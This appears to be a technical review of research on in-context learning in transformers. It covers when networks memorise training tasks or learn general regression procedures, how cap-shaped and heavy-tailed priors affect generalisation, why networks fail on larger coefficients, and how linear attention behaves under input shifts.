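One possible explanation is that the network stores the list only roughly. A test of this idea replaced every stored vector with a small Gaussian cloud, using the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better on new tasks than an estimator based on these clouds, so storing the list imprecisely is not enough to explain its behaviour.

Another possibility is that training stopped too early. A smaller network, with four layers instead of eight and half the width, had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and the threshold stayed in that range with eight times as much data. Below the threshold, the network first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. With up to 1,024 training tasks, this turn came later as the number of tasks, M, increased, roughly in proportion to M^0.47. With more tasks, the turn did not occur within two million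 steps, although the same power law predicts that four times as many tasks would only about double the time before it.

The weights also suggest two kinds of solution. The researchers averaged the weights of a network trained on a finite list of tasks with those of a network trained on a new task in every sequence. For lists of about 8,000 tasks or more, the averaged network had nearly the same training loss as the two originals. For shorter lists, its loss was much higher, as one would expect if the two originals solved the problem in different ways.

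The threshold depends on the network as well as the tasks. Making the small network wider or deeper raised the threshold, while making the larger one wider had no effect. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate.

### Why the number of dimensions matters

We can calculate how many training tasks are enough for linear attention, the simplified form of attention that can carry out a gradient step. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024) did this in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* for one layer trained on M tasks with D-dimensional inputs. They subtracted the error on training tasks from the error on new tasks. A difference of zero means that having seen a task in training gives the model no advantage on it (Letey, 2025, *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*).

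In the limit of many dimensions, many training sequences and long contexts, the difference falls in a straight line as M grows and reaches zero at M = D. For targets without noise it is

error on new tasks − error on listed tasks = 1 − M/D for M < D, and 0 for M > D,

in units where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Noise multiplies the upper expression by a constant but leaves the transition at M = D.

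The reason lies in how little such a layer can learn about its training tasks. Apart from a minor term, it first combines the n examples into

u = (D/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ,

which equals w plus random error when the inputs have variance 1/D in each direction. The variance of this error is about q = (1 + σ²)D/n per component. The layer then predicts x·Γu for a new input x, where Γ is a D × D matrix that training adjusts. With unlimited training sequences, the best Γ is the one that makes Γu as close as possible to w on average. This is an ordinary regression of w on u, with the solution

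Γ = S(S + qI)⁻¹, where S = (1/M) Σⱼ w⁽ʲ⁾ w⁽ʲ⁾ᵀ.

The training tasks affect Γ only through S, which measures how strongly they vary in each direction. If no training task has a component in some direction, S is zero there, and so is Γ. During training, anything u contained in that direction was error, so it was best to ignore it.

Suppose D = 3 and the only training tasks are w = (1, 0, 0) and w = (0, 1, 0). On a new task with w = (1, 1, 1), a long context gives u ≈ (1, 1, 1), but the layer reduces this to (1, 1, 0) and misses the third component. A third training task with a nonzero last component would remove the problem. In general, M < D random tasks leave D − M directions uncovered, and on average a fraction 1 − M/D of a new task's squared length lies in those directions. Once M reaches D, the tasks cover every direction, so S has an inverse, and Γ approaches the identity matrix as the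 context grows and q goes to zero.

With shorter contexts, q stays above zero, and the layer still shrinks its estimate more in directions where the listed tasks happened to vary less. The difference between new and listed tasks then falls only gradually, in proportion to D/M.

The stored-task estimator needs far more tasks because its list must include a vector close to the new one. In D dimensions, it takes on the order of 2ᴰ random vectors for one to point close enough to a given w to account for three quarters of its squared length. This is 256 vectors for D = 8 but about four billion for D = 32. Raventós and colleagues found much slower growth for transformers, whose threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, doubling each time the dimension doubled.

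Both thresholds therefore grow in proportion to D, at about 2,000 tasks per dimension for the transformer and one per dimension for linear attention. They are also thresholds for different things. A layer of linear attention cannot store a list of tasks. Even in the three-dimensional example, it would correctly solve a new task with w = (5, −2, 0), so it has memorised only the plane that contains its training tasks. A deep transformer can learn to recognise individual vectors. Training tasks that cover every direction make a general solution possible for such a network, but storing the list may still give a lower training loss.

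Lu and colleagues also trained small transformers with two blocks of softmax attention, on inputs with 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The difference in performance between new and listed tasks approached zero slightly below M = D. These results don't necessarily conflict with a threshold in the tens of thousands. Lu and colleagues' networks had very narrow layers and trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 10D² sequences, or 64,000 for D = 80, while those of Raventós and colleagues were trained on at least 128 million different sequences. Both the narrow layers and the smaller set of sequences would have made it harder to learn the list.

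The calculation extends to some nonlinear tasks. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, analysed targets of the form y = g(a·x) plus noise, where g is a fixed curve and the direction a changes from task to task. One of their models expands each input into a longer list of fixed nonlinear features, then applies linear attention. For this model, the number of training tasks must grow as fast as the number of features. A 20-dimensional input has 229 features of degree one and two. Another model applies attention to the original inputs and learns g afterwards, so the number of tasks it needs grows only in proportion to the input dimension. The fixed-feature model had one advantage, a lower error on the training tasks when there were few of them and plenty of training data.

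### Three kinds of behaviour on images

In linear regression, a network cannot identify a stored task from the inputs alone, because they carry no information about w. It must also use the outputs in its examples. In image classification, a single picture may be enough to identify the task, so a network could rely on stored tasks in a way that linear regression experiments would not reveal.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made many tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied the pixels of every image by a random matrix and shuffled the ten labels. A transformer then received a series of these images with their labels and had to label the next one. As the number of training tasks grew, its behaviour passed through three stages.

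- **Task memorisation.** With few tasks, the network labelled images from a listed task correctly from the start, and further examples did not help. The image itself was enough to identify the mixing matrix.
- **Task identification.** With more tasks, the network improved as it saw examples, but only on listed tasks. This corresponds to the stored-task estimator in regression.
- **General learning.** With at least 2¹³ = 8,192 tasks, it also improved on tasks with new mixing matrices, and even on images from other collections.

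The table gives the percentage of correct labels after 99 examples, for models trained only on tasks made from MNIST. Guessing would give about 10%. The two comparison methods are an LSTM (an older kind of network) trained on the same tasks as the transformer, and a network that starts from scratch and takes a gradient step after every example.

| Test images | Transformer | Gradient descent | LSTM |
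|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 74 | 70 | 25 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62 | 51 | 28 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53 | 38 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15 | 10 | 11 |

The results on clothing and Japanese characters are strong evidence that the transformer wasn't relying on stored tasks, because no list of digit tasks contains the right answers for these images. The transformer trained on digits did as well on clothing as one trained on clothing. The new tasks may be less different from the digit tasks than they sound, though, because random mixing destroys the shapes in an image and makes a shoe and a digit much more alike. The low scores on photographs are harder to interpret because gradient descent also did badly with so few examples.

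In the image experiments, small transformers did not reach general learning even with many tasks, whereas in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, a smaller network needed fewer tasks to prefer ridge. Both results make sense if a network must be large enough to carry out a general procedure, and any size beyond that makes it easier to store tasks. Even a small transformer can approximate ridge in eight dimensions, but learning from examples is more demanding with images.

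### Does the general solution last?

So far the number of tasks has been the main variable, but the small regression networks that first approached ridge and then left it show that training time matters too. In a simple enough model, it is possible to calculate the whole course of training. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, did so for a single layer of linear attention trained on a fixed set of sequences. The prediction is linear in the layer's weights, so gradient descent in very small steps has an exact solution. In suitable coordinates, a weight that starts at zero has covered a fraction

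1 − e^(−Λt)

of the distance to its final value at time t. The rate Λ is different for each coordinate, and it is high where the training data vary a lot. Training therefore fits the strongest patterns in the data first and the weakest last.

Bai and Huang compared training sets of 10 and 100 sequences for ten-dimensional tasks with 100 examples each. With 10 sequences, the training loss fell almost to zero while the error on new tasks rose, but with 100, that error fell steadily.

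Every sequence in this model has its own task, so the numbers of tasks and sequences change together. Ten tasks would be enough to cover ten dimensions, but ten sequences are far too few to determine the layer's 110 weights. The rise in error is therefore ordinary overfitting to a reused dataset. Lu and colleagues likewise found that the number of training sequences must grow with D², the number of entries in Γ, while the number of tasks need only grow with D. This overfitting cannot occur when each training step uses new sequences. Linear attention also cannot store a list of training tasks, so this model cannot represent a network that learns ridge regression first and the list later.

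Wurgaft and colleagues propose a theory of that change. They treat training as a choice between two predictors, the stored-task estimator and the Bayes estimator under the full prior. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the stored-task estimator is

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

Here ΔL is how much lower the stored-task estimator's training loss is, and ΔK is how much more complex that estimator is. The researchers estimate each predictor's complexity as the compressed size of the code and data it needs, raised to a power β. The stored-task estimator needs the whole list of tasks, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks. The theory predicts that the network's output is an average of the two predictors, weighted by these odds.

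Early in training N is small, the complexity term dominates, and the network behaves like the simpler predictor. Later the better fit of the stored-task estimator outweighs its complexity. The two are equally likely at

N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

A longer list of training tasks increases ΔK and usually reduces ΔL, because the stored-task estimator has to distinguish among more candidates. Both changes raise N*, which grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found is the number of tasks at which N* exceeds the length of the experiment.

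The theory fits well for one with only three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ, which the researchers fitted to part of the data from 11 training runs at a time. They repeated this for different network widths, context lengths and dimensions, and in linear regression the theory explained on average 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions. Wider networks moved to the stored-task estimator sooner, and the fitted complexity penalty fell with width. But the fit covers only sequences from listed tasks, and the size of a compressed file is a crude measure of how hard something is for a transformer to learn.

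The theory also implies that a network should keep drifting towards the stored-task estimator even when the list of training tasks is long. Wurgaft and colleagues report this drift and present it as evidence against the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to the general solution. Their evidence comes mainly from a different task, in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next one. Raventós and colleagues, who studied regression, found no such drift in their small network, even with eight times the data.

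Part of the disagreement may come from what each group measured. Suppose a network's prediction equals ridge, plus a fraction a of the difference between the stored-task estimator and ridge, plus some unrelated error. If the mean squared difference between the two estimators is 1 and the mean squared unrelated error is e², the network's mean squared distance from ridge is a² + e². If further training raises a from 0.02 to 0.05 and lowers e² from 0.010 to 0.002, this distance falls from 0.0104 to 0.0045, even though the network relies more on the stored tasks.

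Raventós and colleagues tracked the distance from ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the distances from both estimators, which largely cancels the unrelated error and leaves a measure of *a*. A network's distance from ridge can therefore shrink even as the comparison places it closer to the stored-task estimator. If *a* kept growing, the distance from ridge would eventually rise too, but that might take far longer than anyone has trained these networks.

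### A race between circuits and a limit on storage

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines the inside of the network and gives a different reason why a general solution might last. The study trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states, its hidden parameter was its table of transition probabilities, and the training list contained K such tables. A network could predict the next state by counting transitions in the sequence so far, which works for any chain, or by identifying the listed chain and using its stored table.

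In the network, replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average revealed a separate circuit for each method. Each circuit consists of the connections where this replacement changed the prediction.

The general circuit is an induction head, a pair of attention layers that earlier work had found in language models. The first layer copies each state into the position after it. The second finds positions whose copied state matches the current one and averages the states there. If the current state is 3, the circuit averages the states that have followed a 3 so far. In its pure form, it only counts these states, without using a list of stored tasks or a prior.

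The memorising circuit turns every pair of neighbouring states into a vector and averages these vectors over the sequence. The average, called a task vector, identifies the chain, and a later layer uses it and the current state to produce the stored probabilities. To check this, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence of one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted using the first chain's stored probabilities.

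With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them directly and never formed an induction head. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a race between the two circuits. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorisation takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better at first gains influence over the output, and the other then receives a weaker training signal. At 94 chains, some networks formed an induction head early and others never did, depending on the random numbers at the start of training.

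Two interventions support the idea of a race between learning the general circuit and memorising the training chains. Slowing the learning of the general circuit, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the number of chains needed for the network to rely on that circuit. Speeding up memorisation, by giving a late layer the identity of the chain in use, raised the number needed about tenfold.

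With more than 94 chains, the general circuit formed first but did not always last. The researchers measured the time from its appearance until the training loss fell below what counting transitions can achieve, which is possible only with some memorisation. This time grew as

(K₂ − K)⁻², with K₂ ≈ 7,000.

By this formula, a network with 6,300 chains takes about 25 times as long to begin memorising as one with 3,500, and at 7,000 the time becomes infinite. A separate estimate puts this limit at about 5,000 chains. The share of listed chains that a network eventually memorised fell as the list grew, and would reach zero at that point if the trend continued.

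One proposed reason that the network stops relying on stored chains is that it can store only a limited number. In a stripped-down version of the memorising circuit, adding a layer to the part that computes the task vector hardly changed the critical number of chains. Removing a layer from the part that turns the task vector into probabilities cut that number by a factor of ten. The network can apparently distinguish more chains than it can store transition probabilities for. The same circuit can also generalise. With an unlimited supply of chains and a large enough task vector, the stripped-down model learned to read the transition frequencies from that vector and predicted about as well as counting transitions would, without an induction head.

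### Do the two accounts conflict?

The two accounts mostly agree when a network can store all its training tasks. In both, the network learns a general solution first and relies on the stored tasks later, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. Both also explain why networks with more capacity memorise more.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Gibson and colleagues about longer lists. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, N* is finite for any finite list that gives the stored-task estimator a lower loss. They note that N* can approach infinity, but only when the list is so dense that the two predictors give nearly the same answers. A list of 7,000 chains is far from that dense, because each chain has 90 free probabilities. The formula therefore implies that a network trained on 8,000 chains will eventually memorise them, while Gibson and colleagues expect that it never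 will.

These predictions conflict about what would happen with unlimited training, and no experiment has settled the question. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from shorter lists, and Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the loss was still slowly falling in their longest runs. The opposite prediction assumes that a network can represent the stored-task estimator for a list of any length. A network with a fixed number of weights cannot do this, so some limit on storage must exist, even if it is not exactly 7,000. The general solution would be temporary for lists shorter than that limit. With longer lists, a network could still drift partway towards relying on the list, for example by memorising its broad features, which would also fit the slow movement in the urn experiments.

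The regression results only partly fit the idea that storage space sets the threshold. The smaller of the two networks that Raventós and colleagues trained had about an eighth as many weights in its layers as the larger one, and its threshold was also about an eighth as high, as one would expect if storage were the limit. But widening the larger network did not raise its threshold. A fixed network should also have room for fewer tasks in higher dimensions, since a vector with 32 components takes four times as much space as one with eight, yet the threshold rose with dimension.

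An experimenter can avoid the problem by drawing a new task for every training sequence, as Garg and colleagues did in their main experiments. The training distribution is then the full prior, so further training can't shift the model towards relying on a fixed list of tasks.

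## Does the model work for task parameters outside the training range?

When every training sequence has a new task, the network has no fixed list of tasks to memorize, but all the tasks still come from the training prior. A perfectly trained network would fail on parameters that the prior excludes, because its estimate is an average of values the prior allows. Real transformers sometimes succeed on such tasks and sometimes fail badly. This seems to depend on whether the new parameters differ from the training parameters in direction or in size.

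### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard and colleagues trained transformers on noise-free linear tasks with ten-dimensional inputs and 50 examples per context. Each task's weight vector had length one and lay within an angle φ of a fixed vector v, so the training tasks formed a cap on the unit sphere. They trained 12 networks, with φ ranging from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere) in steps of 15°. They tested each network on 5°-wide bands of the sphere, up to the band around the pole opposite v.

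Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well on new tasks from inside the cap but badly on tasks outside it. With wider caps, the error was low everywhere and hardly depended on the angle. When the researchers added noise with variance 0.25 to the targets, this transition happened at about 135°. Both figures are approximate because the researchers varied the cap width in 15° steps.

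The threshold stayed near 120° for networks with two, three and ten layers, and for tasks with as few as three dimensions. The three-dimensional result shows that the networks generalise not merely because the training cap covers nearly the whole sphere. A 120° cap contains about 94% of the sphere's surface in ten dimensions, where most of the surface lies close to the equator, but only 75% in three dimensions.

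Other kinds of task gave similar transitions at different angles. When the transformer had to classify inputs by the sign of w·x, the transition came near 135°. For tasks defined by small nonlinear networks with 12 parameters, it came at about 135° when the parameters of each layer were drawn from a separate sphere, and at about 60° when all 12 were drawn from a single sphere.

### Better than the Bayes estimator

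Goddard and colleagues use the closest vector in the cap as their benchmark for the Bayes estimator. For a cap of 120° and a test task at the opposite pole, this benchmark has a squared error of 1. An average of several cap vectors can come closer, but its squared error is still at least 0.25. The transformers did better than the benchmark near the opposite pole even with caps of 45°, well below the size at which their error became uniformly low.

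A network that beats the Bayes estimator outside the cap can't be computing that estimator. This is less surprising for noise-free data, because the Bayes estimator is undefined for data from outside the cap. With noise, it is always defined, so the networks trained on wide caps had not fit their training prior exactly.

Training could hardly have corrected this failure, because the training program would practically never generate a dataset that reveals it. For example, if the training vectors come from a 135° cap and the model is given 50 noisy examples from the opposite pole, the likelihood of those examples under the closest vector in the cap is typically about 10⁻²⁵ times their likelihood under the true vector.

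### What a narrow prior is good for

Networks trained on narrow caps gain accuracy when they have few examples. If all tasks lie within 15° of v, a predictor that ignores the examples and always outputs v·x has an average squared error of only about 0.06. OLS doesn't use the fact that the tasks lie near v, and its average error with n < 10 noise-free examples is 1 − n/10, or 0.5 after five.

Networks trained with φ up to about 90° showed this advantage, beating OLS at small sample sizes on tasks from their own training caps. Above the threshold, the networks performed much like OLS at every sample size, but their error did not fall all the way to zero after ten examples.

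With long contexts, the network trained on the 15° cap did worse than OLS even on tasks from that cap. A correct prior cannot explain this, because the Bayes estimator for the cap, like OLS, is exact once ten noise-free examples determine w. The network had therefore learned a cruder method than the Bayes estimator. Early in training, a network trained on a 45° cap performed like one that received only the component of each input along v, and it began to use the other directions later.

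Noise may raise the threshold because it makes the prior useful for more of the context. Without noise, knowing the cap helps only with the first ten examples, so a general method does almost as well over a context of 50. With noise, the prior still improves the estimate at the end of the context, so a specialised solution lowers the training loss at every position.

### Cap width and number of tasks

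The width of the cap measures how different the training tasks are from one another. To compare the effect of cap width with that of the number of tasks, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks, four for each combination of 12 cap widths and 10 task counts between 4 and 2,048. They counted an error as good if it was below 1% of the largest possible error. At the opposite pole, the largest squared error is 4, which occurs when the estimate points in exactly the wrong direction, so the threshold there is 0.04.

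The networks fell into three regimes. Those trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks even inside their own cap, especially when the cap was wide and the training tasks were far apart. Those trained on more tasks from a narrow cap succeeded inside it but failed outside. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide cap succeeded both inside and outside it. The boundary of this third regime ran diagonally across the diagram, so neither the number of tasks nor the width of the cap was enough on its own to predict the outcome.

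It is surprising that 2,048 tasks were ever enough, since Raventós and colleagues found a far higher threshold for their main network. But these networks trained on only about 7 million sequences, a small fraction of the number used for that network. With short lists of training tasks, networks often learn a general solution first and lose it later, so some of the 480 networks might have reverted to their stored tasks with longer training.

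### Failure on larger coefficients

In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion on an easier problem. Their tasks were noiseless lines f(x) = ax + b, so two examples determine the answer. They trained transformers with a, b and x drawn from a standard normal distribution, then tested them with a and b drawn from wider normal distributions.

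A 12-layer network had almost no error when the standard deviation of the coefficients was 1 or 2. Its mean squared error rose to 1.1 at a standard deviation of 4 and to 73.5 at 10. At 10, always answering zero would give an error of 199, while averaging the targets of the three nearest inputs, a crude method that doesn't use the fact that the functions are lines, gave 4.0. Larger networks did better, but the error at 10 was still 65 with eighteen layers, compared with 153 with one.

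The predictions also leveled off at what Naim and colleagues call boundary values. In one experiment, all coefficients and inputs in training lay between −5 and 5, so no target could exceed 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. When tested on f(x) = 9x, the network's predictions followed the line up to about 30 and then stayed flat. Naim and colleagues concluded that the networks had not learned linear regression, since a network that had estimated the slope and intercept would have kept following the line.

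Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) found the same pattern for polynomials of degree one to six in a follow-up, *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, and tried many remedies. The table gives mean squared errors for straight lines, with the range of the test coefficients in the column headings. Test inputs always lay between −1 and 1, as did training inputs and coefficients unless otherwise noted in the table.

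| Model | ±1 | ±3 | ±5 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 4.3 | 27 |
| Without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 5.1 | 36 |
| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 3.5 | 30 |
| No attention at all | 0.00007 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 42 |
| Trained on ±5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| Trained on ±10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Ridge regression built in | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
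| Always answering zero | 0.44 | 4.0 | 11 | 44 |

### Is the architecture to blame?

Naim and colleagues (2025) propose two architectural causes. One is the normalisation step that most transformers apply just before the output. It rescales the final activation vector so that its length cannot exceed a fixed maximum, which also limits the size of the prediction. The proof holds for any amount of training, so no transformer of this standard design can match OLS for every w, because the correct answers can be arbitrarily large.

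But the ceiling does not explain the errors in the table, because a network trained without the final normalisation had nearly the same error at ±3 and a larger one at ±10. These results also give little support to von Oswald and colleagues' speculation that normalisation might help with larger inputs and targets.

The other proposed cause is attention. As the new input moved away from the training range, the first layer's attention concentrated on fewer positions, until on average it was effectively using about two. This is weak evidence about the results in the table, because the test changed the input and not the coefficients. Making attention more even, either after training or throughout it, did not help. A network that averaged a learned summary of each example, with no attention or normalisation, also failed. Since such different architectures fail in the same way, the more likely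 cause is the limited range of coefficients they were trained on.

Architecture also can't explain why Goddard and colleagues got a better result. Both groups used GPT-2-style transformers with eight attention heads and similar numbers of layers, and Naim and colleagues used wider layers and about four times as many training sequences. The number of input dimensions doesn't explain it either. In another experiment in the 2025 paper, the tasks were random nonlinear functions of ten inputs, and multiplying the targets by 10 raised the error from 23% to 79% of the mean squared target.

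### Direction and size

The most important difference between the studies is that Naim and colleagues tested the model with longer w, which made the targets larger than almost any in training. In the main experiments of Goddard and colleagues, every w had length one, so with standard normal inputs the targets had the same distribution however far w was from the cap.

OLS handles both changes because it has two symmetries. If we rotate all the inputs, its estimate of w rotates with them and the predictions stay the same. If we multiply all the targets by 3, its estimate and predictions also triple. A suitable rotation moves any task outside a cap into it, and the rotated inputs still look like ordinary training inputs. A network with the first symmetry would therefore work on the whole sphere even after training on a 15° cap. A transformer does not have this symmetry built in, but it could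 learn it from a wide cap, which contains tasks in many directions.

The symmetry of scale is harder to learn from such data, because tasks of length one never vary in scale and tasks from a limited range vary only within that range. Naim and colleagues tested for this symmetry directly by multiplying all the targets in ordinary datasets by the same factor. As the factor grew, the transformers' predictions fell further short of the targets, with or without the final normalisation.

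Goddard and colleagues also tested their networks on tasks from spheres of other sizes. Every training task had length one, but networks trained on caps of 45° or more generalised to the same cap on smaller spheres. They report success only for radii below 1, where the targets become smaller and stay within the range seen in training. Garg and colleagues' transformer likewise performed much better with smaller weights than with larger ones.

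The disagreement also comes partly from different standards of success. When Naim and colleagues doubled the range of the coefficients, the error was about 2% of the mean squared target, roughly a thousand times the error within the training range. They describe this as the start of a collapse. In the diagram of 480 networks, the same relative error would have counted as good generalisation. At a coefficient range of ±3, where the error reached 15%, the network would have failed by either standard.

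### Why a wider range costs precision

Training on larger coefficients only partly solves the problem. The table shows that the network trained on ±10 was far better than the standard one on large coefficients but about 14,000 times worse on small ones. A network trained on ±100 had an error above 2,000 at every test range up to ±10. Naim and colleagues describe this as a dilemma between generality and precision.

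Much of the dilemma comes from the loss function. Squared error depends on the absolute size of a mistake, and larger coefficients and inputs make the targets much larger. The mean squared target in training was about 78 for the range ±5, 1,100 for ±10 and 11 million for ±100. On the smallest test tasks, the errors of these three networks were 0.01, 0.13 and about 2,200, which are all between 0.01% and 0.02% of those values. Reducing errors on small tasks further would therefore have barely lowered the training loss.

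One way around this is to divide the targets in each dataset by their typical size, then multiply the network's predictions by the same amount. Naim and colleagues found that this reduced the error far outside the training range but raised the error inside it to 0.10. Building the estimator into the network worked better. In their hybrid model, a transformer turns the inputs into 16 features without receiving the targets, and a fixed ridge regression step fits the targets to those features. Multiplying the targets by any factor multiplies the predictions by the same factor, so the relative error stays nearly constant. However, the designers supplied this model's algorithm, so its success doesn't show that training can discover one.

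The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, derive a bound on the error of the Bayes estimator after n examples. Its main term is proportional to

log(1/p(w)) / n,

where p(w) is the prior density at the true parameter. With a standard normal prior in one dimension, the logarithm grows as w²/2. With a Student's t prior, whose density falls much more slowly, it grows as (ν + 1) log |w|, where a smaller ν means heavier tails. At w = 10 these leading terms are 50 for the normal prior and about 9 for a t prior with ν = 3.

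Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression with 64 examples, using priors with equal variance but different tails. Normal priors gave the lowest error on tasks near the centre of the training distribution, and heavy-tailed priors did best on distant ones. When the list of training tasks was short, heavy-tailed priors lost this advantage, probably because a short list contains few of the rare large parameters that make them useful.

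### A theory of mismatch

*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for how a mismatch between training and test tasks affects the error of a single layer of linear attention. The formula applies to high-dimensional tasks whose parameters come from normal distributions centred on zero. The training and test distributions may vary by different amounts in different directions.

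The idea is easiest to follow with unlimited training sequences. As in the analysis by Lu and colleagues, the layer keeps a fraction s/(s + q) of its rough estimate of w in each direction, where s is the variance of the training tasks in that direction and q is the variance of the estimate's random error. On average, the final estimate therefore misses a fraction q/(s + q) of the true component. If the test tasks have variance c there, the mean squared loss is c(q/(s + q))². Averaging over all D directions gives the misalignment error:

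misalignment = (1/D) Σⱼ cⱼ (q/(sⱼ + q))².

For example, q is about 0.5 when there are twice as many examples as dimensions. At q = 0.5, each unit of test variance adds 0.04 to the sum in a direction where the training variance is 2, and 0.69, about 17 times as much, in a direction where the training variance is 0.1. The rest of the error depends on the test tasks only through their total variance. The full formula also accounts for limited numbers of training tasks and sequences.

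The formula implies that the easiest test distribution with the same total variance as the training distribution is one in which all tasks lie along the direction where the training tasks varied most, rather than the training distribution itself. It also implies that more training tasks can increase the test error if the test tasks lie mainly in directions where the training distribution varies little. In the simplified calculation, extra tasks teach the layer to keep its rough estimate in more directions, which adds random error but recovers little of the component that matters for the test.

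Training on a more specialised distribution than the test distribution can even reduce test error. Letey and colleagues studied 100-dimensional test tasks whose variance in direction j was proportional to j^(−0.9), so a few directions mattered most. When there were few training tasks compared with the number of dimensions, test error was lower if the variance fell more steeply in the training distribution than in the test distribution. A small set of training tasks cannot cover all 100 directions well, so it is better to learn the important ones properly. If the variance fell too steeply, the error increased because the training tasks left out directions that the test still needed. The benefit faded as the number of training tasks grew.

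Letey and colleagues also tested the measure on a two-layer softmax transformer with 20-dimensional tasks. They kept the training distribution fixed and varied the test distribution. Ranking the test distributions by misalignment gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the transformer's error, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A much simpler measure, the ratio of test variance to training variance averaged over all directions, reached 0.96. The corrections for limited data therefore add little predictive power beyond comparing variances in each direction. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) derives a similar error term for tasks confined to a few directions, and this term also grows with the mismatch.

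The theory does not cover either of the main experiments on range. Its tasks are centred on zero, whereas the average of the vectors in a cap points towards v. The test distributions in the transformer experiment all had the same total variance, so a high rank correlation there is not evidence about larger tasks. In the simplified layer, multiplying the targets by 10 also multiplies the prediction by 10, so the relative error stays about the same. The layer therefore cannot reproduce the collapse that Naim and colleagues observed in complete networks, including those with linear attention.

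## What happens when inputs or directions change?

The failures on large coefficients and outside narrow caps came from changes to the hidden parameter w. In a covariate shift, the inputs x come from a new distribution instead, while the distribution of w and the rule that links inputs to targets stay the same.

*A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Ahuja and Lopez-Paz, 2023) applies the idea of covariate shift to whole contexts. A change between training and testing is a covariate shift if the best prediction for the same examples and new input stays the same. One example is training on mostly positive inputs and testing on negative ones. Adding noise to the targets at test time is not a covariate shift, because it changes the best prediction from OLS to ridge regression.

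Input shifts therefore test whether a network computes the Bayes estimator, which parameter shifts can't do. When w lies outside the training prior, even an ideal network can fail, because it relies on a prior that no longer applies. But the Bayes estimator takes the inputs as given, so its formula stays the same when their distribution changes. If w still comes from the training prior and the network fails on unfamiliar inputs, it does not compute that formula for all inputs.

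OLS passes this test easily. Without noise, the targets are y = Xw, and the formula gives

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ(Xw) = w.

Without noise, least squares recovers the weights exactly for any input distribution, as long as at least D of the example inputs are linearly independent. With noise of variance σ², the expected squared error of the prediction at a new input x is σ² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x. Tripling x and every example input leaves this error unchanged. The error becomes large when x points in a direction in which the examples hardly vary, because the data then contain little information about the answer.

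In an early test, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained transformers and a simpler kind of network, which averaged a learned summary of each example, on ten-dimensional tasks with standard normal inputs. They then tested the networks on inputs with the mean of every coordinate moved from 0 to 2 (a "mild" shift) or 4 (a "severe" one). The mild shift made the transformers less accurate, but it hurt them less than it hurt the simpler network. Both kinds of network failed under the severe shift. The networks' ranking on unshifted data did not predict their ranking on shifted data.

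Even the mild shift is large in ten dimensions. A typical mildly shifted input is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ times as probable under the training distribution as under the test distribution. For the severe shift, the ratio is about 10⁻³⁵. The Bayes estimator is still defined for these inputs, but a network could hardly have learned to handle them during training.

### A matrix fixed during training

For one layer of linear attention, the effect of an input shift follows from a formula. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, trained such a layer on noise-free tasks with N examples each and inputs of covariance Λ, a matrix that records how much the inputs vary in each direction. They proved that gradient descent in very small steps, from suitable starting weights, reaches the lowest possible loss. The trained layer then predicts

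xᵀ C⁻¹ u, where u = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ and C = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (t/N)I,

with n the number of examples at test time and t the total variance of the training inputs. For long training contexts, C is close to Λ.

OLS has almost the same form, xᵀ(XᵀX/n)⁻¹u, but it calculates the matrix XᵀX/n from the examples in the context. The trained layer's weights instead contain a fixed matrix, roughly the covariance of the training inputs. The layer's predictions therefore match those of OLS only when the test inputs have that covariance.

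With many examples, u is close to Λ′w, where Λ′ is the covariance of the test inputs, so the layer predicts roughly xᵀΛ⁻¹Λ′w. This formula gives the effect of each kind of shift.

| Change at test time | Layer's prediction, with long contexts |
|---|---|
| Any new w | w·x |
| Noise added to the targets | w·x |
| New input from another distribution, examples unchanged | w·x |
| All inputs multiplied by 2 | 4 w·x |
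| All inputs multiplied by 3 | 9 w·x |

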